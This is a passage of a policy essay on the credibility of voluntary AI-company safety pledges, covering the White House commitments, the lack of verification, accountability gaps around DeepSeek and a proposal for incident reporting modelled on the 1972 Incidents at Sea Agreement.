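A pledge can lose credibility even if nobody breaks it. The White House signatories agreed to release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. Scharre called this clause "a gaping hole", because other people can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public. Meta released its Llama 2 model the same week as the pledge, and nothing in the commitments prevented an uncensored version of one variant from appearing online within a day.

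Fist wanted a way for companies to prove they had met each commitment, but nobody built one. Any government that cited the commitments abroad was therefore relying on promises that, as the scores from Wang and colleagues showed, outsiders could only partly confirm.

The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states choose soft law, or leave out monitoring and dispute resolution, when this makes their commitments less credible. A state's use of company pledges is less puzzling, since it risks less of its reputation on someone else's promise. For the same reason, foreign governments should give announcements of such pledges less weight.

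Evidence that lapsed pledges have damaged a country's standing is hard to find. Alvin Wang Graylin reported from Shanghai that Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would honour agreements. Their main grievances were export controls and trade blacklists, so broken company pledges are unlikely to have caused this doubt. But more company pledges would probably not reassure them, because they wanted to know what the American government itself would do.

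### Doubt about who answers for a promise

DeepSeek signed the Chinese companies' pledge in 2024 and is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin. It is still unclear who is responsible for DeepSeek's conduct, and a foreign official worried about one of its models could easily be unsure whether to contact the company, CAICT, CnAISDA or a ministry. None of them appears to have publicly accepted responsibility for making sure DeepSeek keeps its promises.

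Graylin argues that the United States lacks both officials with a clear role in carrying out a technical AI agreement with China and a domestic coalition that would sustain one. A list of American companies willing to test their models does not identify which official Beijing should contact when a test goes wrong.

Abbott and colleagues point out that orchestration breaks the chain of electoral accountability, because elected leaders cannot command the partners they rely on. British voters can remove a minister who announced the Seoul commitments, but the next minister will have no more power over a company in Paris or San Francisco.

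One proposal that Graylin heard in Shanghai would avoid much of this doubt. Its supporters want governments to agree on common categories for AI incidents, a standard format for reports and a way to decide which are urgent. Their model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union made while they were adversaries. Each government would also have to name an office to send and receive the reports, which the signatories of the Paris Call have not yet agreed to do.
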